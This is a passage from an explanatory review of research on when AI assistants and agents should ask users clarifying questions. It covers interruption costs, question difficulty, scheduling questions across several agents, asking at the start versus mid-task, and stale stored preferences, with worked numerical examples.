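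More recent work with AI assistants also supports interrupting people between steps. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students wrote programs with a GPT-4 assistant that offered help unprompted. The students engaged with 53 per cent of its 398 interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35 per cent. The other 12 per cent disrupted the students, who dismissed the message or undid the change. They rated the disruption at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for an assistant that only responded to requests. A version of the unprompted assistant that also showed where it was working and what it was about to do was rated 3.8.

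A pause in typing was a bad time to interrupt, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. The interventions included offers of help and code edits as well as questions, so the percentages may not hold for clarifying questions. If a user ignores a clarifying question, the interruption may be slight, but the assistant still doesn't have an answer.

### Easy and hard questions

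A question can be quick to read but hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right. To rule out as many speeds as possible, it splits the range in half and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which the user can't tell apart.

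A popular way of choosing questions at the time, called volume removal, favoured questions like this. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by its own measure, no question scores higher than one whose options are all identical. They recommended expected information gain instead, and showed that it can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ).

H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is about what the user will say, and H(answer | θ) measures how unsure a user with preference θ would be about which option to pick. If the two options are identical, the user picks at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the question scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the possible users would definitely pick one option and half the other, the question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

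Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and those in the simulations preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from these questions. In separate tests with simulated users, adding an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

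Hard questions take more effort to answer, and the answers are less reliable. In the flight example with a 70 per cent belief in "cheap", the answer's value falls from 2 to 0.5 when its reliability falls from 90 to 75 per cent. In Zou and colleagues' study, a few questions accounted for most of the wrong answers, so an assistant could avoid many errors by dropping or rewording those questions.

### When questions pile up

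A tenth question may be more of a burden than the first. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) summarizes earlier research, which found that people who consider a survey burdensome tend to give poorer answers, give up partway and refuse later surveys. Tired respondents may also rush, according to *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*. But in a 2014 experiment with face-to-face interviews, Lynn found that the length of one survey had no effect on whether people took part in the next.

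People may also judge a long list of questions more harshly later on. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people either 46 or 123 questions by phone. Those who finished rated the two versions about the same, but in a follow-up survey, a far higher proportion of people were positive about the short version than the long one. A developer who asks for ratings only at the end of a conversation could miss this effect.

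Users of an assistant benefit from their own answers, so they may put up with more questions than survey respondents do. Zou and colleagues ran their study in two versions. In one, the program used the correct answers whatever participants said. Participants answered an average of 11 questions per product, and 14 per cent said they stopped because they were tired. In the other, the program used the participants' own answers, about 12 per cent of which were wrong. Participants answered an average of 21 questions per product, and 34 per cent said they stopped because they were tired. Wrong answers probably sent the program in the wrong direction, so it asked more questions.

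The error rate stayed about the same as participants answered more questions. This is only weak evidence that people don't become careless, because participants could stop whenever they liked, so the later answers came from those willing to continue. The researchers had also already removed anyone who seemed to answer at random.

### How users react to being asked

People often like being asked, at least when the question is good. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit most. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports on a search engine that showed some users a clarifying question with clickable answers. Sessions in which people used this feature had 16.6 per cent less dissatisfaction than the search engine's sessions overall. However,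 users chose whether to click, so those who did may have been easier to satisfy anyway.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran a controlled experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, and then made a recommendation that followed those answers. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements in the participant's instructions. For example, a participant who needed a smart lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

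Of the participants who answered the assistant's questions, only 17 per cent agreed that doing so took extra effort. The group as a whole was slightly more satisfied with the assistant, rating it 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 in the other group. But these participants checked its work less, spending 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52 per cent of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They accepted 60 per cent when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere.

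Some of the extra trust was justified. After the questions, the recommendations fit participants' preferences better, and participants accepted more of the correct ones (76 per cent, compared with 61). Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether people checked less because the assistant had asked or because they recognized their own answers in the result. In either case, the time spent answering is only part of a question's burden on the user, who may also overlook a mistake such as a lock that arrives too late. They suggest that assistants do extra checks on the parts they have asked about.

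### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents at once can't answer all their questions immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. One of its examples is a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent is missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and can't finish without it. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

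Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records, do other work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question in that period. After asking, an agent can continue working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The aim is to minimize the total of four costs:

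- w for each period in which a task is unfinished, with a higher w for more urgent tasks;
- c for each search;
- κ for each question sent, which represents the interruption;
- η for each answer, which represents the manager's time.

A question that an agent withdraws in time costs κ but not η.

**Searching the records.** Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that a search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

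q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k).

Each failed search makes another less worthwhile because it lowers the probability that the records contain the answer. If that probability starts at p = 0.6, and each search has probability α = 0.5 of finding the answer if it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, the probability that the records contain the answer falls to 0.43, so the second search succeeds with probability 0.21. If that also fails, the third succeeds with probability 0.14.

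**When to ask and when to stop searching.** Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left only needs to count its failed searches. It should ask after a certain number of failures. It may then continue searching while the manager is unavailable, and should stop after a number of failures that can be higher or lower than the number for asking. Once it has asked, another search is worthwhile if

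q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the manager from answering, which is worth η. It also avoids an average wait of 1/a periods, with a penalty of w per period. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, an agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures.

When the agent should ask depends on κ, the penalty for interrupting the person. If κ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. If it had already asked, it would stop searching after five failures. It should try a sixth search before asking because a success could still avoid the penalty of 60.

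**Why a busy agent should often ask sooner.** One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off its question. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose that one search is enough to find the answer if it is in the records, that p is 0.5 and κ is 1, and that the other numbers are as before. The expected total costs are then:

| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask immediately |
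|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with other work can do it while the manager answers, but not while it searches. It should therefore ask immediately, which raises from 50 to 75 per cent the probability that the manager has to answer. The saving is small in this example. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they examined. They conclude that developers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

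**Why each question's priority depends on the others.** A simple system would give each question a score based on its own task and have the manager answer the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the manager is always available, and one search shows whether an answer is in the records. Task A is urgent (w = 4), and its answer is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B is less urgent (w = 1), with a probability of 0.10. Task C is the least urgent (w = 0.5), and only the manager knows the answer. The expected costs depend on which question the manager answers first:

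| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is also waiting, the manager should start with B while A's agent searches the records. That search will probably succeed, leaving the manager free to answer C next. If the manager answered A first, B and C would probably both still need an answer. A's score would therefore have to be higher than B's in the first case and lower in the second, although nothing about A or B has changed.

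Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues use a pairwise method to estimate the cost from smaller problems. They calculate each task's lowest cost if it had the manager to itself, then add an extra cost for every pair of tasks that share the manager. For example, suppose two tasks with w of 4 and 1 can't progress without the manager, who is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. In each period, the method picks the plan with the lowest estimated total cost.

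They tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible, and in the worst case it was 1.87 per cent above. It was also cheaper on average than three standard rules:

- 18 per cent cheaper than always asking, most urgent task first;
- 31 per cent cheaper than always asking, in random order;
- 29 per cent cheaper than working until stuck, searching once and then asking.

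Most of this saving remains without the pairwise costs. A version of the method that leaves them out weighs searching against asking for each task separately, and the full method's total cost was only 1.1 per cent lower on average. Coordination matters more when more agents share the manager, and the difference grew to 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method with language-model agents that carried out four purchases at a time. When the manager was rarely available and search costs were high, the method's average cost was 11 per cent lower than that of the version without pairwise costs, but the average covers only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. When the manager was always available and search costs were high, both versions performed the same as always asking.

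The "manager" in this test was a script, and the model leaves out much of what interruption studies have found. In the model, interrupting is equally disruptive at every moment, and the manager never gets tired or gives a wrong answer. The agents also never act on a guess, so the model doesn't apply to an assistant that could book the likelier flight and fix any mistake later.

### Who decides what a question costs

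Wang and colleagues chose the values of κ and η themselves. Dong and colleagues used a fixed penalty and describe modelling the real mental effort as an open research problem. The formula that Bıyık and colleagues use allows the penalty to rise as the user sees more similar questions, but someone still has to choose how much it rises. In the models that Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) present in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, how much a search assistant should ask depends on how much effort answering takes relative to the alternatives. They say that researchers still need to measure that effort.

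If a developer sets one figure for how much a question disrupts people, it will be too low for some and too high for others. Mark and colleagues found that people who were more open to new experiences or had a greater need for structure finished interrupted work faster. Users could choose the figure themselves, much as they could set the thresholds in Horvitz's LookOut, but few people know how much a question disrupts them. Dong and colleagues argue that users should at least be able to decline a question. An assistant could treat frequent refusals as a sign that its figure is too low.

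A more basic objection is that the user's time and the quality of the outcome have no common unit. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, subtract a penalty for asking a question from bits of information. The problem disappears when the question takes and saves the same thing, as when a few seconds spent answering save the user the time of writing a new search query. In the flight example, someone has to convert time into money or some other common measure.

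A rough conversion of time into money is often good enough. Suppose the traveller values an hour at £30, so a question that takes a minute costs 50p. If the assistant has a 30 per cent chance of booking the wrong flight, and the traveller would pay £50 to avoid that, a reliable answer is worth £15. The assistant should ask even if the true cost is ten times the estimate. But suppose the assistant is choosing between two seats and has no idea which one the traveller prefers. If the right seat is worth £1 more, the answer is worth 50p, the same as the estimated cost of asking, so a small error in the estimate could change the decision. One such mistake hardly matters, but mistakes can add up over a long task, which may contain hundreds of choices this small.

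## Asking everything at the start or each thing when it comes up

If a travel assistant asks a new user to fill in a form at the start, it doesn't have to interrupt them later or wait for replies, and it can reuse the answers on the next trip. But the user may spend time on questions that never matter, and must answer them before seeing any real flights or hotels.

Newman (2024) describes this second problem in a thesis on robots that help people. Researchers often show people an abstract situation and ask which solution they think they would prefer. The answers are burdensome to collect and may not match what people prefer in the real situation. They also don't capture changes of mind while the person and the robot work together. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* adds that before training starts, people know least about what information would help the agent.

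### Comparing the costs

Suppose the form covers 20 preferences, and each question takes the user 1 unit of effort at the start and 3 in the middle of a task, where it also interrupts them. These numbers are invented. The form always takes 20 units, but the total for asking each question when it comes up depends on how many of the preferences ever matter.

| Chance that each preference ever matters | Ask everything at the start | Ask each thing when it comes up |
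|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 12 |
| 33⅓% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |

If a question puts a burden of u on the person at the start and m later, asking at the start has the lower expected burden when the chance that the question ever matters is above u/m, which is one third here. The number of questions doesn't affect this threshold, so the assistant can apply it to each question separately. Suppose four of the preferences each have an 80 per cent chance of mattering and the other 16 each have a 5 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent, but asking about the four at the start and the rest only when they come up gives an expected burden of 4 + 16 × 0.05 × 3 = 6.4, about half that of leaving every question until later.

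The more often someone uses the assistant, the more questions are worth asking at the start. A preference with a 5 per cent chance of affecting any one trip has a 23 per cent chance of affecting at least one of five trips, and a 40 per cent chance over ten. By the eighth trip, filling in a form covering 20 such preferences is less of a burden than answering questions as they come up, even if the assistant stores each answer. If it doesn't store them, the form is less of a burden by the seventh trip, and the burden of answering again keeps growing with every trip after that.

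The comparison so far assumes that every answer is worth having. Suppose an answer would improve a booking by 4 if a particular choice came up, but there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will. Before the trip, the expected benefit of the answer is 0.8, which is less than the burden of giving it, 1. Once the choice has come up, the benefit is 4 and the burden is 3. The assistant should therefore leave this question off the form but ask it if the choice comes up.

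It also assumes that early and late answers are equally good. Suppose each preference has a 50 per cent chance of mattering, answers on the form are right 80 per cent of the time, and answers about real options are right 95 per cent of the time. If acting on a wrong answer is as bad as 10 units of effort, the form takes 20 units of effort and its mistakes add an expected 20. Just-in-time questions take 30 units of effort, but their mistakes add an expected 5, so their total is now lower, at 35 against 40.

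### Learning and acting in one process

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) makes a more general argument for waiting to ask. It compares two ways to build an agent. In reward learning, the agent first learns what the person wants and then acts on it. In assistance, one policy (a rule for choosing the next action) covers both learning and acting, so the agent can work for a while, ask something, and carry on.

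An assistance agent can still ask everything first, so its best plan is at least as good as that of an agent that has to learn before it acts. Its plan is better when some of the work doesn't depend on the answer, or when a question may turn out not to matter.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie while the person it is baking for is out. The robot doesn't know which filling the person wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling later. It would need to know how the person likes to dispose of spoiled food only if the ingredients had gone bad. A robot that had to learn everything first would wait for the person to come home before it started, and might ask about spoiled food unnecessarily.

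Being able to ask later also gives an assistant a reason to keep options open. If an airline will hold a fare for a day without charge, a travel assistant can hold both the cheap flight and the direct one overnight and ask in the morning. An assistant that expected no further answers would have no reason to hold both, and would book the one the user probably prefers.

The assistant can also infer some things before it asks anything. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have already arranged their homes and workplaces to suit themselves, so a robot can learn about their preferences by looking at those places. This works especially well for things the robot should leave alone, which people tend to forget to mention. The robot can start with what it infers and revise it as it interacts with the person.

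The argument is about the best possible plans, which can be very hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with proving that helping a person whose behaviour follows a fixed pattern is equivalent to solving a POMDP, the model of acting under hidden information that Boutilier used for elicitation. Laidlaw and colleagues' own Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant can help dig the foundation while knowing little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

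With a standard learning algorithm, PPO, the assistant built at most 7 per cent of the house, even after careful tuning. AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the simulated player's actions and the rewards, then plans with those predictions, built 27 per cent. The player placed or broke 158 blocks with its help, compared with 200 alone, and the finished building was closer to the goal. The assistant learned about the house by watching the player build, so the result is better evidence for learning while acting than for asking questions late.

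Theory for repeated interactions is also recent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for a person and an assistant who interact many times. They measure how much worse the pair does than it would have with the best joint strategy in hindsight.

### What happened when the questions stopped early

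*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when an agent gets all its answers at the start. The system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and asking which they preferred. A network learned to predict these choices, and the agent practised the behaviour that the network scored highly. People typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer, and taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour.

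The system normally asked questions throughout training. In one test, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start. A program that knew the true score supplied the answers, so the answers contained no human error. The agents performed poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same long rally endlessly.

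The early clips showed only what an untrained agent does. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had compared, and the network's predictions there could be wrong even though the goal had not changed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback as the agent learns. A form for travellers could have a similar gap, because it covers only the situations its designer thought of.

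They still usually asked more questions early on. The rate of questions fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the agent received about as many answers between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The early answers gave the network a reasonable start, and the later ones covered the new situations.

Later practice has not always followed this advice. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) singles out direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of comparisons people have already made. The paper also notes that methods that learn from such comparisons often can't evaluate actions unlike those in the data. A fixed set is convenient because nobody has to be available to answer questions during training. The Pong result shows the risk of relying on one, though a model that is already capable may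 stray less from the examples than an agent that learns from scratch.

### Asking only at important moments

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) developed a method for asking a few questions while a robot or car is operating. In their main example, a simulated car drives on a crowded motorway for someone whose preferred speed, lane and following distance it doesn't know. Before the drive, it learns how to drive for people with many different preferences. During the drive, it estimates how likely the user is to have each of these preferences.

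At each moment, the car considers questions that offer the user a choice between two actions. It calculates the value of information for each question and asks the one with the highest value, but only if that value is above a threshold. For example, when a slow car is ahead, an aggressive driver might want to overtake on the right, while a cautious one would slow down. The user's answer helps the car choose what to do now and learn something about their driving style.

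The calculation postpones questions about later choices. To rate an action, the car works out how well the drive would go for each possible user if it took that action and then drove exactly as that user wanted. It then averages the results, weighting each by how likely it thinks that user is. The average is too optimistic, because the car may still not know what the user wants at the next junction. But if different users would want different things there, a question will be valuable, and the car can ask it then. The calculation also favours actions that leave several good choices open.

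The researchers compared this method with two others, one that asked at random and one that asked when the car was uncertain how good its best action was. Each of 22 people answered questions on five simulated drives with each method. The main results were:

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it asked at important points (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
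| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions that repeated the previous one | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from the user's preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The speed results cover only people who cared more about speed than about staying in a particular lane. The value-of-information method did significantly better than random questions on all five survey questions, but significantly better than the uncertainty method only on whether it asked at important points. The uncertainty method mostly repeated its questions, which suggests that they often didn't resolve its uncertainty.

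The threshold serves the same purpose as the question cost, but Myers and colleagues set it to produce the number of questions they wanted. They also assume that people answer immediately, which isn't realistic for a car in city traffic. They suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead so that people have time to think, which means the assistant sometimes has to ask a just-in-time question well before the choice.

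### How the value of an answer falls during a task

An agent that asks late may already have built a lot of work on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. Each task left out one or more of four kinds of information:

- the goal, such as what file format the user wants;
- an input, such as where the data is;
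- a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range;
- the context, meaning background knowledge about the task.

They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent did more work that depended on it. They express this as

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t)),

where VoI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start, and half of the actions so far depend on it, it can now add at most 20 points. Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise quickly for goals, which affect almost everything an agent does, and more slowly for inputs.

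The formula is a rough guide at best. It assumes that agents can't undo their actions, but they can often delete a file and write another. It also counts only the share of actions so far that depended on the goal. If an agent has taken a single action and that action depended on the goal, C is already 1, and the formula gives the answer no value even though the agent has barely started.

The experiment used 84 task variants from three collections. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany has office work in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real code. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Each model tried each variant with all the information from the start, with the information missing throughout, and with the information arriving after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent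 of the number of actions the same model took when it had everything from the start. With three attempts under each condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

The agents couldn't ask questions in this part of the study. Instead, they received the missing information in a message written as if the user had just remembered it, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This setup separates the value of the answer from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one.

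The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
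| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas. Learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it at 30 per cent gave only a quarter of the original benefit, and by 70 per cent it gave none. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Models that weren't told this produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to throw away three to five actions. At 90 per cent, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

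Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, because agents can find some of it by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database. But on MCP-Atlas, providing information about inputs 30 or 50 per cent of the way through raised success by only 3 points, out of a possible 24. By that measure, it lost its value at least as quickly as information about goals. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit the conclusion better, since information about inputs still raised success by 16 points, out of a possible 20, when it came at 50 per cent.

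**Late answers.** The researchers' results contradict the claim in their abstract that any kind of information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a constraint 90 per cent of the way through succeeded with probability 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never did. Late information about goals and inputs also helped there. On MCP-Atlas, late information about goals made almost no difference, and the lower score for information about inputs at 90 per cent comes from only 28 task-model pairs.

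A late answer can do harm. In one office task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted their work. But these results don't support a general rule that an agent should stop asking questions after the midpoint of a task.

The numbers are noisy, too. Several SWE-Bench Pro scores are higher than when agents had full information from the start, and success on TheAgentCompany was so low that timing made little visible difference. MCP-Atlas is uninformative about constraints because agents did no better with full information than without it. There were too few context tasks to draw a conclusion. In a stricter statistical test, only information about goals and constraints showed a clear benefit, and only when agents received it within the first 30 per cent of a task that would fail without it.

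Delay also led to more unnecessary work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the information arrived that did not appear in the fully informed run rose from zero, when it arrived 10 per cent of the way through, to 22 per cent, when it arrived 90 per cent of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38 to 53 per cent. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an agent may learn something useful from an action it turns out not to need.

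In a separate test of when models ask questions, three of the models could question a simulated user. Each completed 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average timing of first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
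| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not given |

The models chose when to ask, but their instructions warned them that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Even so, Gemini never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", although it asked in about half of the sessions and every task was missing something. They also conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, that conclusion relies mainly on the sharp fall on MCP-Atlas. However, the models asked their questions on TheAgentCompany, where early information about the goal made no reliable difference. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

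The results don't mean that an assistant should ask everything at the start. A question about the file format first matters when the assistant begins to write the file, so asking it then still counts as early. Waiting becomes a problem when the assistant notices the question too late. In the example with 20 preferences, suppose the assistant usually notices a missing preference only after doing work that has to be redone, which adds 4 to the burden of each late question and raises it from 3 to 7. Asking at the start is then less of a burden on average whenever the chance that a preference matters is above one in seven.

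### Asking once and storing a rule

An assistant can also ask a few questions at the start, turn the answers into general rules, and ask again only when the rules stop working. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that does this.

CLIPR begins with about ten examples of the tasks it will face, without the right answers. A language model looks for ways the options differ, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent snacks. It asks the user about these differences until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a question limit (ten in the main tests). It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot." One rule can settle many later choices, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about each drink.

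CLIPR asks only about differences that affect at least one of the example tasks, so it is less likely than an ordinary form to ask about things that will never matter. This works only if the examples resemble the tasks the user will later want done.

An adaptive version also monitors how often its choices are right. It considers asking again when

average accuracy so far − latest accuracy > α · σ,

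where σ is the standard deviation of its past accuracy and α sets how large a drop it tolerates. The researchers used α = 1.5 in the main tests. If average accuracy is 85 per cent and σ is 6 points, the system reacts when accuracy falls below 76 per cent. A language model then decides whether the mistakes are worth investigating, asks the user a question if they are, and drafts new rules if the answer calls for them. The system adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well on the tasks it has already handled.

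Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with five language models on three sets of household tasks. In each task, several actions met the request but only one fitted the user's preferences. They compared it with GATE, which also asks questions but works from the conversation itself without turning it into rules. The average accuracy was:

| Tasks | No preference information | GATE | CLIPR, initial rules only | Adaptive CLIPR |
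|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.2% | 62.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Tidying a house | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Fetching objects | 33.8% | 58.8% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the questions at the start, and the later ones added no more than two points. But the simulated users had fixed preferences, so once the initial rules were good, the assistant had little left to learn from later questions. Later questions were more useful when the initial rules were bad. The adaptive version improved significantly when it started with no rules or with rules opposite to what the user wanted, though it recovered less in the second case.

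The researchers also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five open questions about their kitchen preferences. They then tested the systems on 55 decisions. On the 14 decisions similar to the training examples, adaptive CLIPR was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for GATE and 61 per cent for CIPHER, a system that learns from corrections. On the other 41, which included new objects and social situations, CLIPR scored 87 per cent, GATE 85 per cent and CIPHER 81 per cent, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two, and about 94 per cent agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

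The study used a fixed preference profile for all three systems, so it doesn't show how well stored rules work for someone whose preferences change. The adaptive version also needs feedback on its mistakes. In the tests, the researchers could compare its choices with an answer key, but in ordinary use it would depend on corrections from the user. If the user misses a wrong booking or doesn't mention it, the measured accuracy stays high and the assistant keeps applying the same rule.

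## When stored preferences go out of date

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant in January to book the cheapest flights. In May the traveller starts a job with long hours, and by July would rather pay more to fly direct. The January answer is now a stale preference, meaning a stored preference that the person no longer holds. It became stale through preference drift, a change over time in what a person or a population prefers. A new job, a new baby, an injury, a friend's enthusiasm or the assistant's own recommendations can cause this drift.

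The assistant can only infer a change in preferences from records that are getting older, some of which may conflict. But old records are often still right, and conflicting ones don't always mean that someone has changed their mind.

### Conflicting records without drift

Suppose that in March a traveller chose a cheap flight with a layover, and in April an expensive direct one. If they travelled alone in March and with a small child in April, both preferences still hold, and the assistant should store each with its context instead of replacing the older one.

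*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can keep such preferences apart. In one example, a researcher wants to focus on classical methods when writing a paper with Dr Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and to embrace computational methods when writing with Dr Park. The researcher never states this as a rule, but reveals it through feedback on the assistant's drafts.

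The test has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In a third of them, the user had the opposite preference in a different context. In another third, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context, which is true drift. The rest contained no such conflict. Kim and colleagues tested whether ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could identify which preference applied to the new request. At best, half of a model's output matched the user's preference, and no model captured more than 65 per cent of what the user wanted. The users were simulated and the histories were short, so real histories are probably harder.

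The traveller may instead have tapped the wrong button in April. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, two answers to the same two-way question will disagree 18 per cent of the time even if the preference never changes. That rate doesn't depend on the time between answers, whereas disagreement caused by drift grows with the gap. A developer can therefore estimate mistakes and drift separately by asking some users again after a few days and others after several months.

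Repeated contradictions are the main clue that a single user's preference has changed. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) inferred people's interests from their social media activity. They treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change, and they required much more evidence for a lasting preference than for a short-term one. This caution prevents false alarms, but an assistant will keep using the old preference while it waits for repeated evidence.

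The average answer can also change because different people are answering. Suppose 60 per cent of an airline's customers want the cheapest fare in January but only 45 per cent do in July, because more of the July customers are business travellers. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in who is being asked among the reasons why the preferences in a dataset shift. An assistant that books what most people want should respond to this shift, but the shift gives it no reason to doubt what a particular traveller said in January.

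### How quickly a stored answer ages

A simple model shows how drift affects a stored answer. Suppose the traveller wants either cheap or direct flights, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that they switch from one to the other. If p is the probability that the stored answer is right this month, next month it is

0.95 · p + 0.05 · (1 − p) = 0.9 · p + 0.05.

The second term on the left is there because someone who has switched may switch back. Starting from a correct answer, the probability that it is still right after t months is ½ · (1 + 0.9^t). Its advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a tenth every month. If acting on a wrong answer costs 10, the expected loss from relying on the stored answer is:

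| Age of the answer | Chance it is still right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 0.50 |
| 2 months | 90.5% | 0.95 |
| 3 months | 86% | 1.36 |
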